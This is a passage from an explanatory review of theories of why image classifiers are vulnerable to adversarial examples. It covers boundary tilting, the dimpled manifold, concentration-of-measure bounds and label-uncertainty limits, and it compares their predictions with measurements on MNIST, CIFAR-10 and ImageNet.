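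The other claim is that linearity is the primary cause in real networks. If so, making a network more linear should make it more fragile, and making it less linear should make it more robust. Curvature penalties made networks more linear, at least as measured on the loss, yet robustness increased. One-step training made the loss far less linear, but robustness under strong attacks stayed at or near zero. RBFI networks are the main success for less linear units, but their robustness also depended on limiting how steeply the units respond. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that a network is fragile when its response to many small aligned changes is large compared with the gap between its classes, whether that response is linear or curved.

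The εmn argument takes the weights as given. An attacker can exploit weights whose total is large compared with the gap between the classes, but even the narrower claim doesn't explain why training would produce such weights when safer ones may exist for many tasks.

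## Decision boundaries that lie close to the data

Training produces weights that an attacker can exploit, possibly because it checks a classifier only on real images, which occupy almost none of the space of possible pixel values. Setting the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at random produces an image that looks like television static. Researchers therefore think of real images as lying on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions inside the much larger pixel space, like a crumpled sheet of paper, which is a two-dimensional surface inside a three-dimensional room.

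A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. Training determines where the boundary crosses the data manifold, because mistakes there raise the loss, but it barely constrains the boundary elsewhere. If the boundary runs close alongside the manifold, the classifier can label every real image correctly and still change its answer after a short step off the manifold.

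Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, made this idea precise. They give each class its own manifold and call a classifier robust only if it is correct everywhere within a distance ε of each manifold. A 20-dimensional manifold in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional pixel space has a codimension of 3,052, meaning that 3,052 independent directions lead off it. The region within ε of the manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, so a classifier can be right on the whole manifold and wrong in much of the region around it.

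High codimension gives an attacker many directions to try, but it does not make errors inevitable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest training example, is robust if the training examples cover the manifolds densely enough. The number of examples it needs depends on the dimension of the manifold, not that of the pixel space. They also describe simple cases where adversarial training needs far more examples if it guarantees correct answers only within ε of the training images.

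The best place for the boundary also depends on the norm. Suppose two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 3,072 dimensions. In the ℓ2 norm, the best boundary is the sphere halfway between them, 0.15 from each. The best boundary in the ℓ∞ norm comes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.014 from the inner sphere, according to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula. Moving a boundary away from the data in one norm can therefore leave it close in another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain why a network that Mądry's group had trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept only 35% accuracy when another team attacked it in the ℓ2 norm.

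### Tilting a flat boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how a boundary could end up close to the data in the linear case. They compare every linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the closer average. Its boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them. Another flat boundary through the same midpoint is tilted by some angle δ, and its distance from each class average is

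L cos δ

where L is half the distance between the averages. At δ = 0 the boundary is as far from both averages as it can be. As δ approaches 90°, it almost touches them.

Tilting the boundary changes few answers if the images hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. A corner pixel that is almost black in every handwritten digit is an example. A classifier could give it an enormous weight with little effect on real digits, but an attacker could then change the answer by brightening it slightly. For normally distributed data, the share of images that get a different label when the tilt in such a direction increases from θ₁ to θ₂ is

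(1/π)[arctan(√r tan θ₂) − arctan(√r tan θ₁)]

where r is the variance in the direction of the tilt divided by the variance in the direction that the classifier used before. If r is one millionth, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, yet it cuts the distance from the average image to the boundary to about a sixth.

On this account, a linear classifier should resist attack if nothing tilts its boundary. To show this, Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and gave equal weight to every pixel on the right. To change its answer, an attacker had to shift the right half past mid-grey, which a person would also see as a change of class.

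The account predicts that adversarial perturbations will follow directions in which the data vary little. It also predicts that regularisation, a penalty on large weights, will make these perturbations less effective, because a classifier needs large weights to separate images by tiny differences. Tanay and Griffin tested both predictions by replacing 5% of their two-class images with pure noise. The boundary tilted by only 3° with regularisation, but by 87° without it, as the classifier fitted every noise image in the training set. Barely visible, high-frequency perturbations, much like those that fool deep networks, then changed the unregularised classifier's answers.

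They found the same pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST with seven strengths of regularisation. The tilt ranged from 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Below that strength, the classifiers began to overfit and their weights shifted towards low-variance directions.

Regularisation no longer helped when the images were whitened first. Whitening is a common method of rescaling data so that they vary equally in every direction. A classifier then does not need large weights to use a direction that had low variance, so the penalty on large weights does not discourage this. The classifier trained on whitened images got only 1.5% of test digits wrong, but its boundary was tilted by essentially 90°, and a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer. Rounding errors had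 left a tiny variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening had magnified it.

Both predictions held for linear classifiers that work directly on pixels. Tanay and Griffin suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks also come from overfitting, through a curved equivalent of tilting, but admitted that they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively. The penalties that Moosavi-Dezfooli's and Qin's teams used do make deep networks more robust. They act on a network's response to pixel changes, which the whitening result suggests a useful penalty must do. However, neither team measured whether its penalty reduced the network's use of low-variance directions.

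*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) finds that adversarial examples lie closer to the data manifold when the network has trained against a stronger attack. It proposes that adversarial training works by removing the tilt of the decision boundary, which would explain this finding. Because the conjecture was proposed to explain the finding, it needs a separate test.

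If tilting came only from overfitting, some other classifier would be more robust and at least as accurate on clean images. But Mądry's adversarially trained network was more robust and less accurate on clean images. This is another difficulty for the overfitting part of the hypothesis, though a defender can reply that the better classifier exists and training did not find it.

### A boundary with dimples

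Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how a curved boundary might come close to the data during training. In the first few passes through the data, the boundary moves towards the manifold until it lies almost flat against it. In a slower second phase, it forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. They compare the boundary to a thin metal sheet being hammered into shape. Most updates move the boundary towards the manifold, because misclassified images pull it past themselves and correctly classified images barely affect it.

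They add that networks develop steep gradients roughly perpendicular to the manifold. With a steep gradient, a shallow dimple is enough for a confident answer, which makes the network easier to train. It also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a short step. Because that step leads off the manifold rather than towards images of the other class, the perturbation looks like noise.

Shamir's team trained small networks on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three, so that they could watch the two phases directly. The boundary approached the data within a few passes and then formed dimples. For CIFAR-10 they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly at first and then fluctuated. The fall fits the model but is weak evidence that the boundary lies along the manifold. The distance was already small before training, as the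 theorems on random networks imply, and an average distance does not show the boundary's orientation.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces (2023)*, by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, gives theoretical support to part of the model. They study the network

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

which has m neurons and d inputs. Each wᵢ starts with random entries of variance 1/d, each uᵢ is fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m, and only the wᵢ change in training. All the training data lie in a flat subspace with k dimensions.

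A short calculation shows why such a network is fragile. Each training step adds a combination of training inputs to wᵢ. Those inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. That part has no effect on the network's output for any input in the subspace, so it never affects the training loss. It does affect the output as soon as an attacker leaves the subspace. If a share a of the neurons is active on some input, the part of the output's gradient that points off the subspace has a length of about

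√(a(d − k)/d)

With half the neurons active, d = 3,072 and k = 20, this comes to 0.7. An output of 1 therefore changes sign after a step of about 1.4, if few neurons switch on or off along the way. By comparison, an input whose values are around 1 in size has a length of about 55.

The calculation supports the prediction that the gradient has a large part perpendicular to the data, but it gives a different reason from Shamir's. The steep slope is left over from the random starting weights, and the network does not develop it to make training easier. Smaller starting weights would reduce the slope, as would weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The effect of weight decay is in line with Tanay and Griffin's prediction about regularisation. The argument does not carry over directly to photographs, because they are not confined to a flat subspace and training on them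 can change the weights in many more directions.

### Which way the perturbations point

Shamir and colleagues tested the claim about perpendicular gradients on real images by estimating the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Making small changes to those numbers and observing how the rebuilt image changes shows which directions run along the manifold. They then divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. A larger ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold.

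In a space with n dimensions, random noise is also nearly perpendicular to any surface with far fewer dimensions, k. Its ratio is about √(n/k), which is the useful baseline for comparison. They also ran attacks that could move only along the manifold and measured how much further these attacks had to move.

| Data set | Pixel values (n) | Manifold dimensions (k) | Ratio for attacks | Ratio for random noise | Distance along the manifold, compared with a free attack |
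|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.68 | 7.00 | 3.64 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.23 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.50 | 6.48 | 5.70 times |

The networks' gradients point mostly off the manifold, but on two of the three data sets they do so less than a random direction would. On MNIST, about 7% of a perturbation's squared length lay along the manifold, compared with 2% for random noise. The perturbations were closer to perpendicular to the manifold than noise only on CIFAR-10.

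The longer distances in the last column add little independent evidence. If one fifth of the gradient's length lies along the manifold, a step confined to the manifold must be about five times as long to have the same effect. The last column should therefore roughly repeat the ratio for attacks, and it does. Perturbations do point mostly off the manifold, as predicted, but this would be true of almost any classifier. The more specific claim, that training makes the gradients perpendicular to the manifold, is at best partly supported.

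The estimated manifold is also inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it was 7.88, about 26 times the average length of a successful attack that avoided the manifold's directions. With an error that large, the autoencoder may give the wrong directions for the manifold near the original image.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoided this problem by measuring the boundary without estimating a manifold. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest step to the boundary, then for the shortest step at right angles to the first, and continued for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. In standard networks, the perturbations remained hard to see in all 50 directions.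 The boundary also stayed fairly close along most of the random combinations of these directions that they could measure, although for the standard network up to 60% of the combinations left the valid pixel range before reaching it. These results are strong evidence that the boundary lies close to images across a broad region, and they count against the idea that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets.

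The evidence on dimples is mixed. In standard networks, the boundary tended to curve around the image, as a dimple would. But Shamir's team expected adversarial training to deepen the dimples and make the boundary turn more sharply. Paiton and colleagues found that it moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The prediction failed where they measured, though the boundary could turn more sharply elsewhere.

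Errors on the data manifold are a more general problem for these accounts. Stutz, Hein and Schiele reported in 2019 that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that an attacker confined to it can also find errors. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that fragility off the manifold cannot be the full explanation. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that errors on the manifold also occurred with artificial data on concentric spheres.

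Stutz's team regarded errors on the manifold as failures of generalisation, like ordinary test errors but found by deliberate search. Shamir's pictures fit this view. When an attack on a CIFAR-10 aeroplane was confined to the manifold, it coloured the plane and shortened its wings until it began to resemble a bird. This change is larger and easier to interpret than a typical adversarial perturbation. Errors on and off the manifold may therefore have different causes, and boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold mainly address those off it.

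### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli give the name perceptual manifold to the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class:

{x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the network's confidence that image x belongs to class c. Their hypothesis is that this set has so many dimensions that it passes close to every image, including images of other classes.

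They illustrate the idea with a toy model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. Each direction perpendicular to the ellipsoid adds that much.

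For D = 3,072, the first term is 509 when d = 20, 470 when d = 250 and 2 when d = 3,060. These correspond to distances of about 22.6, 21.7 and 1.4. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so only the last distance is within the budget.

Even in the toy model, high dimension alone does not bring the set within the attacker's limit, because the second term depends on the ellipsoid's size. If R is close to zero, the two terms add up to D/6 = 512 whatever d is, so a tiny ellipsoid is far from most images even at full dimension. With the radii that Salvatore's team chose, their simulation gave a squared distance of about 50 at full dimension. That is a distance of about 7, four times the attacker's limit.

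To estimate the dimension for real networks, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times and calculated the participation ratio of the resulting images:

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

Each λⱼ is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and it is lower if a few of those ten directions account for most of the variance.

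They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and that a random image would be further from a set with fewer dimensions. They tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found both trends. The participation ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The squared distance from random noise to the set rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. However, a network's robustness did not fully determine the dimension of its sets. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class.

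They also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They sampled images that matched descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" far better than real photographs usually do. The participation ratio was above 135,000, out of 150,528 pixel values. The result was statistically indistinguishable when they replaced the description with a string of random letters.

### What the dimension estimate measures

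A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if it is above 0.9 for one image, it is also above 0.9 for every image close enough to that one. The set therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional ball around each image in it, and its true dimension is 3,072 for robust and fragile networks alike. The same is true of human vision, since a person can still recognise a cat under faint noise. The figure of 10 describes how photographs in a data set vary, and the set of all images that people would call a cat is much larger. Comparing 3,060 with 10 therefore exaggerates the difference between networks and people.

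The participation ratio measures how widely the sampled images spread, which depends on where the search starts. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. A fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a short search, so the final images are still close to the starting noise. A robust network requires a longer search, which moves the images towards shared patterns and lowers the ratio. For a few classes of the most robust networks, the final images looked like horses, dogs or deer. This also explains the CLIP result, because a short search barely changes the noise, whatever the text.

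If the search began from images of a single flat colour, the starting points would vary in only three directions, one each for red, green and blue. A short search would probably leave the ratio low, so a fragile network could appear to have a low-dimensional set.

The two predictions are not independent of each other or of robust accuracy. The search used to test them is a gradient-following attack that starts from noise. Its length gives the distance, and the spread of its endpoints gives the dimension. Most of the attacks used to measure robust accuracy also follow gradients. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with masked gradients, which removes one source of error. They also found that distances measured from photographs closely tracked those measured from noise, though it is hardly surprising that networks that are hard to attack from one starting point are also hard to attack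 from another.

The confidence threshold of 0.9 adds a bias because it lengthens the search for robust networks. These networks are typically only 60–70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so the search has to go beyond their normal confidence. Standard networks are often more than 95% confident, so the search can stop below their normal level. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the trend remains.

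Both predictions were partly borne out. The trends appeared, but they support the predictions only if the estimate is linked to the size of the set, which is unproven. The trends also do not show that high dimension causes fragility. Adversarial training makes a network respond less to small changes in its input, which would raise robust accuracy, lengthen the search and lower the participation ratio together. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks specifically to reduce the dimension. A more direct test would penalise the estimated dimension during training, without using adversarial examples, and then measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

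## Unavoidable error in high dimensions

Several theorems show that, for certain kinds of high-dimensional data, if a classifier makes a few ordinary mistakes, then almost every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong, however it was designed and trained. This suggests that a decision boundary close to the data is not always a fault of training, because sometimes no better boundary exists.

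These theorems rest on concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if every set with noticeable probability, say 1%, lies close to almost all of the distribution's points. Let μ be the distribution of images and E the set of images that a classifier gets wrong. The probability of E is the clean error, or risk. Let E⁺ be the set of all images in E or within a distance ε of it. An attacker who can move an image by up to ε can cause an error exactly when the image lies in E⁺, so the probability of E⁺ is the error under attack, or adversarial risk.

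Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define the concentration function h as the smallest adversarial risk that any error set could have if its clean error is at least α:

h(μ, α, ε) = inf { μ(E⁺) : μ(E) ≥ α }

For every classifier f, it follows that

AdvRisk(f, ε) ≥ h(μ, Risk(f), ε)

Mahloujifar had proved this theorem earlier with Dimitrios Diochnos and Mohammad Mahmoody. The proof is short because the classifier's own error set is one of the sets over which h is minimized. The theorem holds for any data, but it rules out high robust accuracy only when h is large. If h is 90% at a clean error of 1%, no classifier with that clean error can have a robust accuracy above 10%, but if h is 2%, the theorem allows up to 98%. The quantity 1 − h is called the intrinsic robustness of the data at that clean error.

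### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

On an ordinary globe, a round cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches only 11° from the pole, and an average point is about 79° from the cap's edge. In 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies in a narrow band around the equator, wherever one places the poles. A cap that covers 1% therefore has to reach almost to the equator, which brings it close to nearly every point.

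Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a bound on classifiers. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. The bound follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes grow the least when enlarged, and Daniely used a similar inequality for random networks. No arrangement of the errors does better than a round cap. Robustness is also expensive: to double the distance, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 2 in a million.

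Gilmer's team trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to tell a sphere of radius 1 from a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The team then ran an attack that could move only along the sphere, so every point it reached was a valid input with a known label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

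They also trained 60 networks, four for each combination of three designs and five training-set sizes. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum the formula allows. These networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

One of the three designs shows why a few errors remain. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

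Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1

where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, more than half of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. On a typical input, coefficients that are too large cancel others that are too small. An attacker can shift the input towards the directions with bad coefficients, where the errors no longer cancel.

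When the same network received an unlimited supply of new points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. The theorem therefore describes the consequences of a small error rate but does not show that the error rate is unavoidable. The spheres also differ from photographs in that a perturbation of 0.18 is hardly imperceptible, since it is more than half of the 0.3 gap between the two classes.

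### Bounds for images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with a generative model, a function g that turns a list of d random numbers z into an image. They assumed that the numbers follow a normal distribution and that g is smooth, so that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. Take any classifier that assigns no class to more than half of the images. A perturbation of size η can change its answer on at least this share of them:

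1 − √(π/2) e^(−η²/2L²)

With η = 2L, the share is 83%. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as z, that length is about √d. For L = 1, the perturbation is about 20% of an image's length when d = 100 and about 2% when d = 10,000.

The bound does not depend on clean error. It concerns changes in an answer, whether or not the original answer was right, so it applies to perfect classifiers and to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision resists small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many random inputs. Opponents of the high-dimensional account can therefore use evidence that people are robust to argue that real images do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

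The same paper offers an explanation for why one perturbation often fools several networks. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, a single perturbation changes both answers for most images. The guaranteed share of such images is the share given above minus 2δ. This explanation accommodates the fact that perturbations transfer between networks rather than predicting it, because that fact was already well known.

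Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without a generator. All possible images with n pixel values fill an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, compared with an even spread. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube, a random image of the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least

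1 − U e^(−2πε²)/(2πε)

If a class is evenly spread, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 succeeds on at least 99.97% of images. That length is small compared with the distance between opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube, which is 55.

Real classes are far from evenly spread. If every pixel value in a class stayed within half of its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, ten times the largest ℓ2 change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows.

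The bound is weaker still in the ℓ∞ norm, which most tests use. Suppose a classifier labels images only by whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5. This divides the cube in half, but in any number of dimensions, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the label of only about 6% of uniformly distributed images. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets nearly match their ℓ∞ bound, so a better proof could not strengthen it much.

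### Measuring concentration in real images

The account can explain the failures of real classifiers only if real images are concentrated enough to make those failures unavoidable. An early check by Gilmer's own team went against this key prediction. The team constructed a set that held 1% of MNIST images and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the rest of the data. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so it was far more fragile than its error rate required.

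Nobody can compute h exactly for photographs, because their distribution is unknown and there are infinitely many possible error sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a general method for estimating h, which replaces the distribution with a sample of images and searches a limited family of sets. For the ℓ∞ norm, they placed boxes (rectangles in many dimensions) over dense clusters of training images and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then enlarged this error set by ε and counted the test images inside the enlarged set. For the ℓ2 norm, they built the error set from a union of balls.

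Apart from sampling error, a search of this kind can only err by overestimating h, because it may miss a set that grows less than the one it found. Finding an error set that hardly grows is therefore good evidence that the data are not concentrated, but finding only sets that grow a lot may just mean that the search was poor.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched a simpler family of sets, called half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat surface, such as all images whose average brightness is above some level. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so the attacker can only move images into this half-space if their brightness is already within 8/255 of that level.

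They compared the two methods on artificial data drawn from a normal distribution in 784 dimensions, where the true minimum adversarial risk is known. With a clean error of 5% and ε = 1, it is 25.95%. The half-space method gave 26.37% and the boxes gave 89.75%, so the boxes can miss the best set by a wide margin.

The table compares these error sets with real classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks. The most recent classifier is the most robust CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Its clean accuracy is 93.6% and its robust accuracy is 75.28%.

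| Data set and budget | Error set or classifier | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boxes (2019) | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Half-space (2021) | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Mądry's network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes (2019), high clean error | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry's network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes (2019), low clean error | 5.94% | 18.13% |
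| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Half-space (2021) | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in RobustBench (2026) | 6.4% | 24.72% |

In 2019, the MNIST result seemed to favour the account. Mądry's network failed on 10.70% of images under attack, and the estimate using boxes put the minimum failure rate at 8.28%, so Mahloujifar and colleagues judged that the network was close to the limit. The half-space estimate later removed that support by lowering the minimum to at most about 1.75%. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the observed failure rate and the estimated minimum was already 24 percentage points in 2019, and Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration could not explain it.

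Neither paper compares the 2026 classifier with the 2019 boxes, so this calculation is new. The boxes with a clean error of 5.94% are the closest match, and the gap in error under attack is 24.72 − 18.13, or 6.6 points. Classifiers have therefore nearly reached the 2019 estimate. But the boxes understate the room for improvement, because the half-space has a similar clean error and leaves a gap of 18 points. Even the half-space gives only an upper bound on h, so the true gap may be slightly larger.

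The comparison also mixes two definitions of an error. In the theorem, the classifier makes an error if it disagrees with the true label of the altered image, while RobustBench uses the label of the original image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, classify the definitions in use and recommend the theorem's version as the default. The two versions agree as long as no permitted change alters what the picture shows, which is the usual assumption at 8/255. They would differ on any image that the attack makes ambiguous to people as well.

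A simpler argument against the prediction does not require a search for error sets. The function h never decreases as clean error rises. The 2026 classifier has a clean error of 6.4% and fails on 24.72% of images under attack, so h is at most about 25% at any lower clean error. The standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has a clean error of 5.22% and fails on every image under attack, so concentration can force at most a quarter of those failures. This argument relies on AutoAttack finding nearly all of the 2026 classifier's errors, but the half-space result supports the same conclusion and does not depend on any attack.

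The key prediction therefore failed on both data sets for the usual ℓ∞ budgets. The ℓ2 results were similar. On MNIST with a budget of 1.5, Mahloujifar's team found a set that grew from 1.08% to only 2.12%. The best classifier they knew of had a clean error of 1% but failed on 20% of images under attack.

### Limits that take labels into account

A defender of the account can object that no sensible classifier would have errors like these, such as being wrong on exactly the brightest 5% of images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) makes this objection precise. The function h depends only on where the images lie, so shuffling all the labels would not change it. For two overlapping clusters of points, one for each class, the error set that grows least lies on the far side of one cluster, where the right answer is obvious. Real classifiers make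 most of their mistakes between the clusters.

Zhang and Evans therefore required the error set to contain ambiguous images. They used CIFAR-10H, a data set that records how a number of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people choosing the assigned label) + (share choosing the most popular other label)

If everyone agrees with the assigned label, the uncertainty is 0. If 60% say "cat", the assigned label, and 40% say "dog", it is 0.8. The average uncertainty over all test images was below 0.1. Among the images that the leading robust classifiers got wrong, it was between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans considered only error sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

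This raised the estimated minimum adversarial risk. For a classifier with a clean error of about 8%, the estimated maximum robust accuracy fell from 90% under standard concentration to about 82%. The best classifier at the time reached 66%. Of the 26 points between its clean and robust accuracy, concentration alone accounted for 2 and ambiguous images for another 8, which leaves 16 unexplained. The 2026 classifier reaches 75.28%, which closes more than half of that remaining gap, although its maximum may be slightly higher because its clean error is lower.

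The 82% estimate applies only to classifiers whose mistakes are about as ambiguous as those of existing networks, because the threshold of 0.17 comes from those networks' mistakes. A better classifier might make different mistakes. The search used unions of cubes and balls, so it may have missed sets that grow less. But the search method does not explain the whole difference, because the same search gave higher ceilings when Zhang and Evans dropped the requirement about labels.

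They also let a robust classifier abstain on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on all of them. The classifier therefore fails on most of these ambiguous images, but there are too few of them to explain much of its error.

Arjun Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and Prateek Mittal took another approach that uses labels, in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019). Suppose an attacker can change a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same image. Whatever a classifier answers for that image, it is wrong about one of the two originals. The method pairs images from one class with images from the other that are close enough for this to happen. If the classes are equally common and a share s of each can be paired this way, every classifier must fail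 on at least s/2 of images under attack. Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to move one distribution onto another, gives the largest possible s.

Unlike the boxes and half-spaces, this method gives a minimum error on the sampled images that no classifier can beat, and it does not assume any clean error. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, two images can be perturbed into the same image only if they differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value, which is rare for photographs of different things. Prescott and colleagues report that the bound is close to zero for ℓ∞ attacks, which makes it uninformative. A finite sample probably also contains fewer close pairs than the full distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that Bhagoji's team did not work out how the result for a sample relates to the underlying distribution.

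### Enlarging the images

If high dimension causes vulnerability, adding pixels should make a classifier easier to fool. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived a specific rate from the way engineers initialise networks. To keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer, they give each weight a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. An ℓ∞ attack adds up d such weights, so it shifts the output by about

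ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d

In Goodfellow's εmn formula, the average weight size m shrinks as inputs are added, so the total grows more slowly than d. Simon-Gabriel's team proved the √d rule for untrained ReLU networks of almost any design, including convolutional ones.

They then tested it by enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, copying each pixel, and training networks with the same number of parameters on each size. After ordinary training, the total size of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, so it was eight times larger for the largest pictures than for the smallest. Vulnerability grew with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same. The attacks were limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, compared with the usual limit of about 3%, so the results mainly concern how networks respond to very small changes in an image.

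Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size and, when strong enough, removed it. It gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every image size, as if the network had first shrunk the pictures back to 32 pixels. A classifier can shrink them by averaging each block of copied pixels. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε on the large picture then changes each average by at most ε, so the large picture is no harder to classify robustly than the small one.

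Shafahi and colleagues proved a corresponding result for the ℓ2 norm. Every classifier for 28 × 28 MNIST digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length ε if and only if every classifier for digits enlarged b times per side is vulnerable to perturbations of length bε. The enlarged image's ℓ2 norm is also b times as large, so the perturbation is the same size relative to the image. In their experiments, standard networks became much more fragile on enlarged digits. After adversarial training, each doubling of the image's width and height doubled the perturbation needed to fool the networks, as the theorem implies for the best possible classifiers.

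The two teams agree that extra pixels alone do not make robust classification harder, but disagree about where the remaining vulnerability comes from. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute it to the networks. They point out that neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, and that higher resolution should help a classifier. Their second experiment supports this. Adversarial training on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, sorted into 12 broad classes, gave better results with the original 256-pixel images than with reduced ones.

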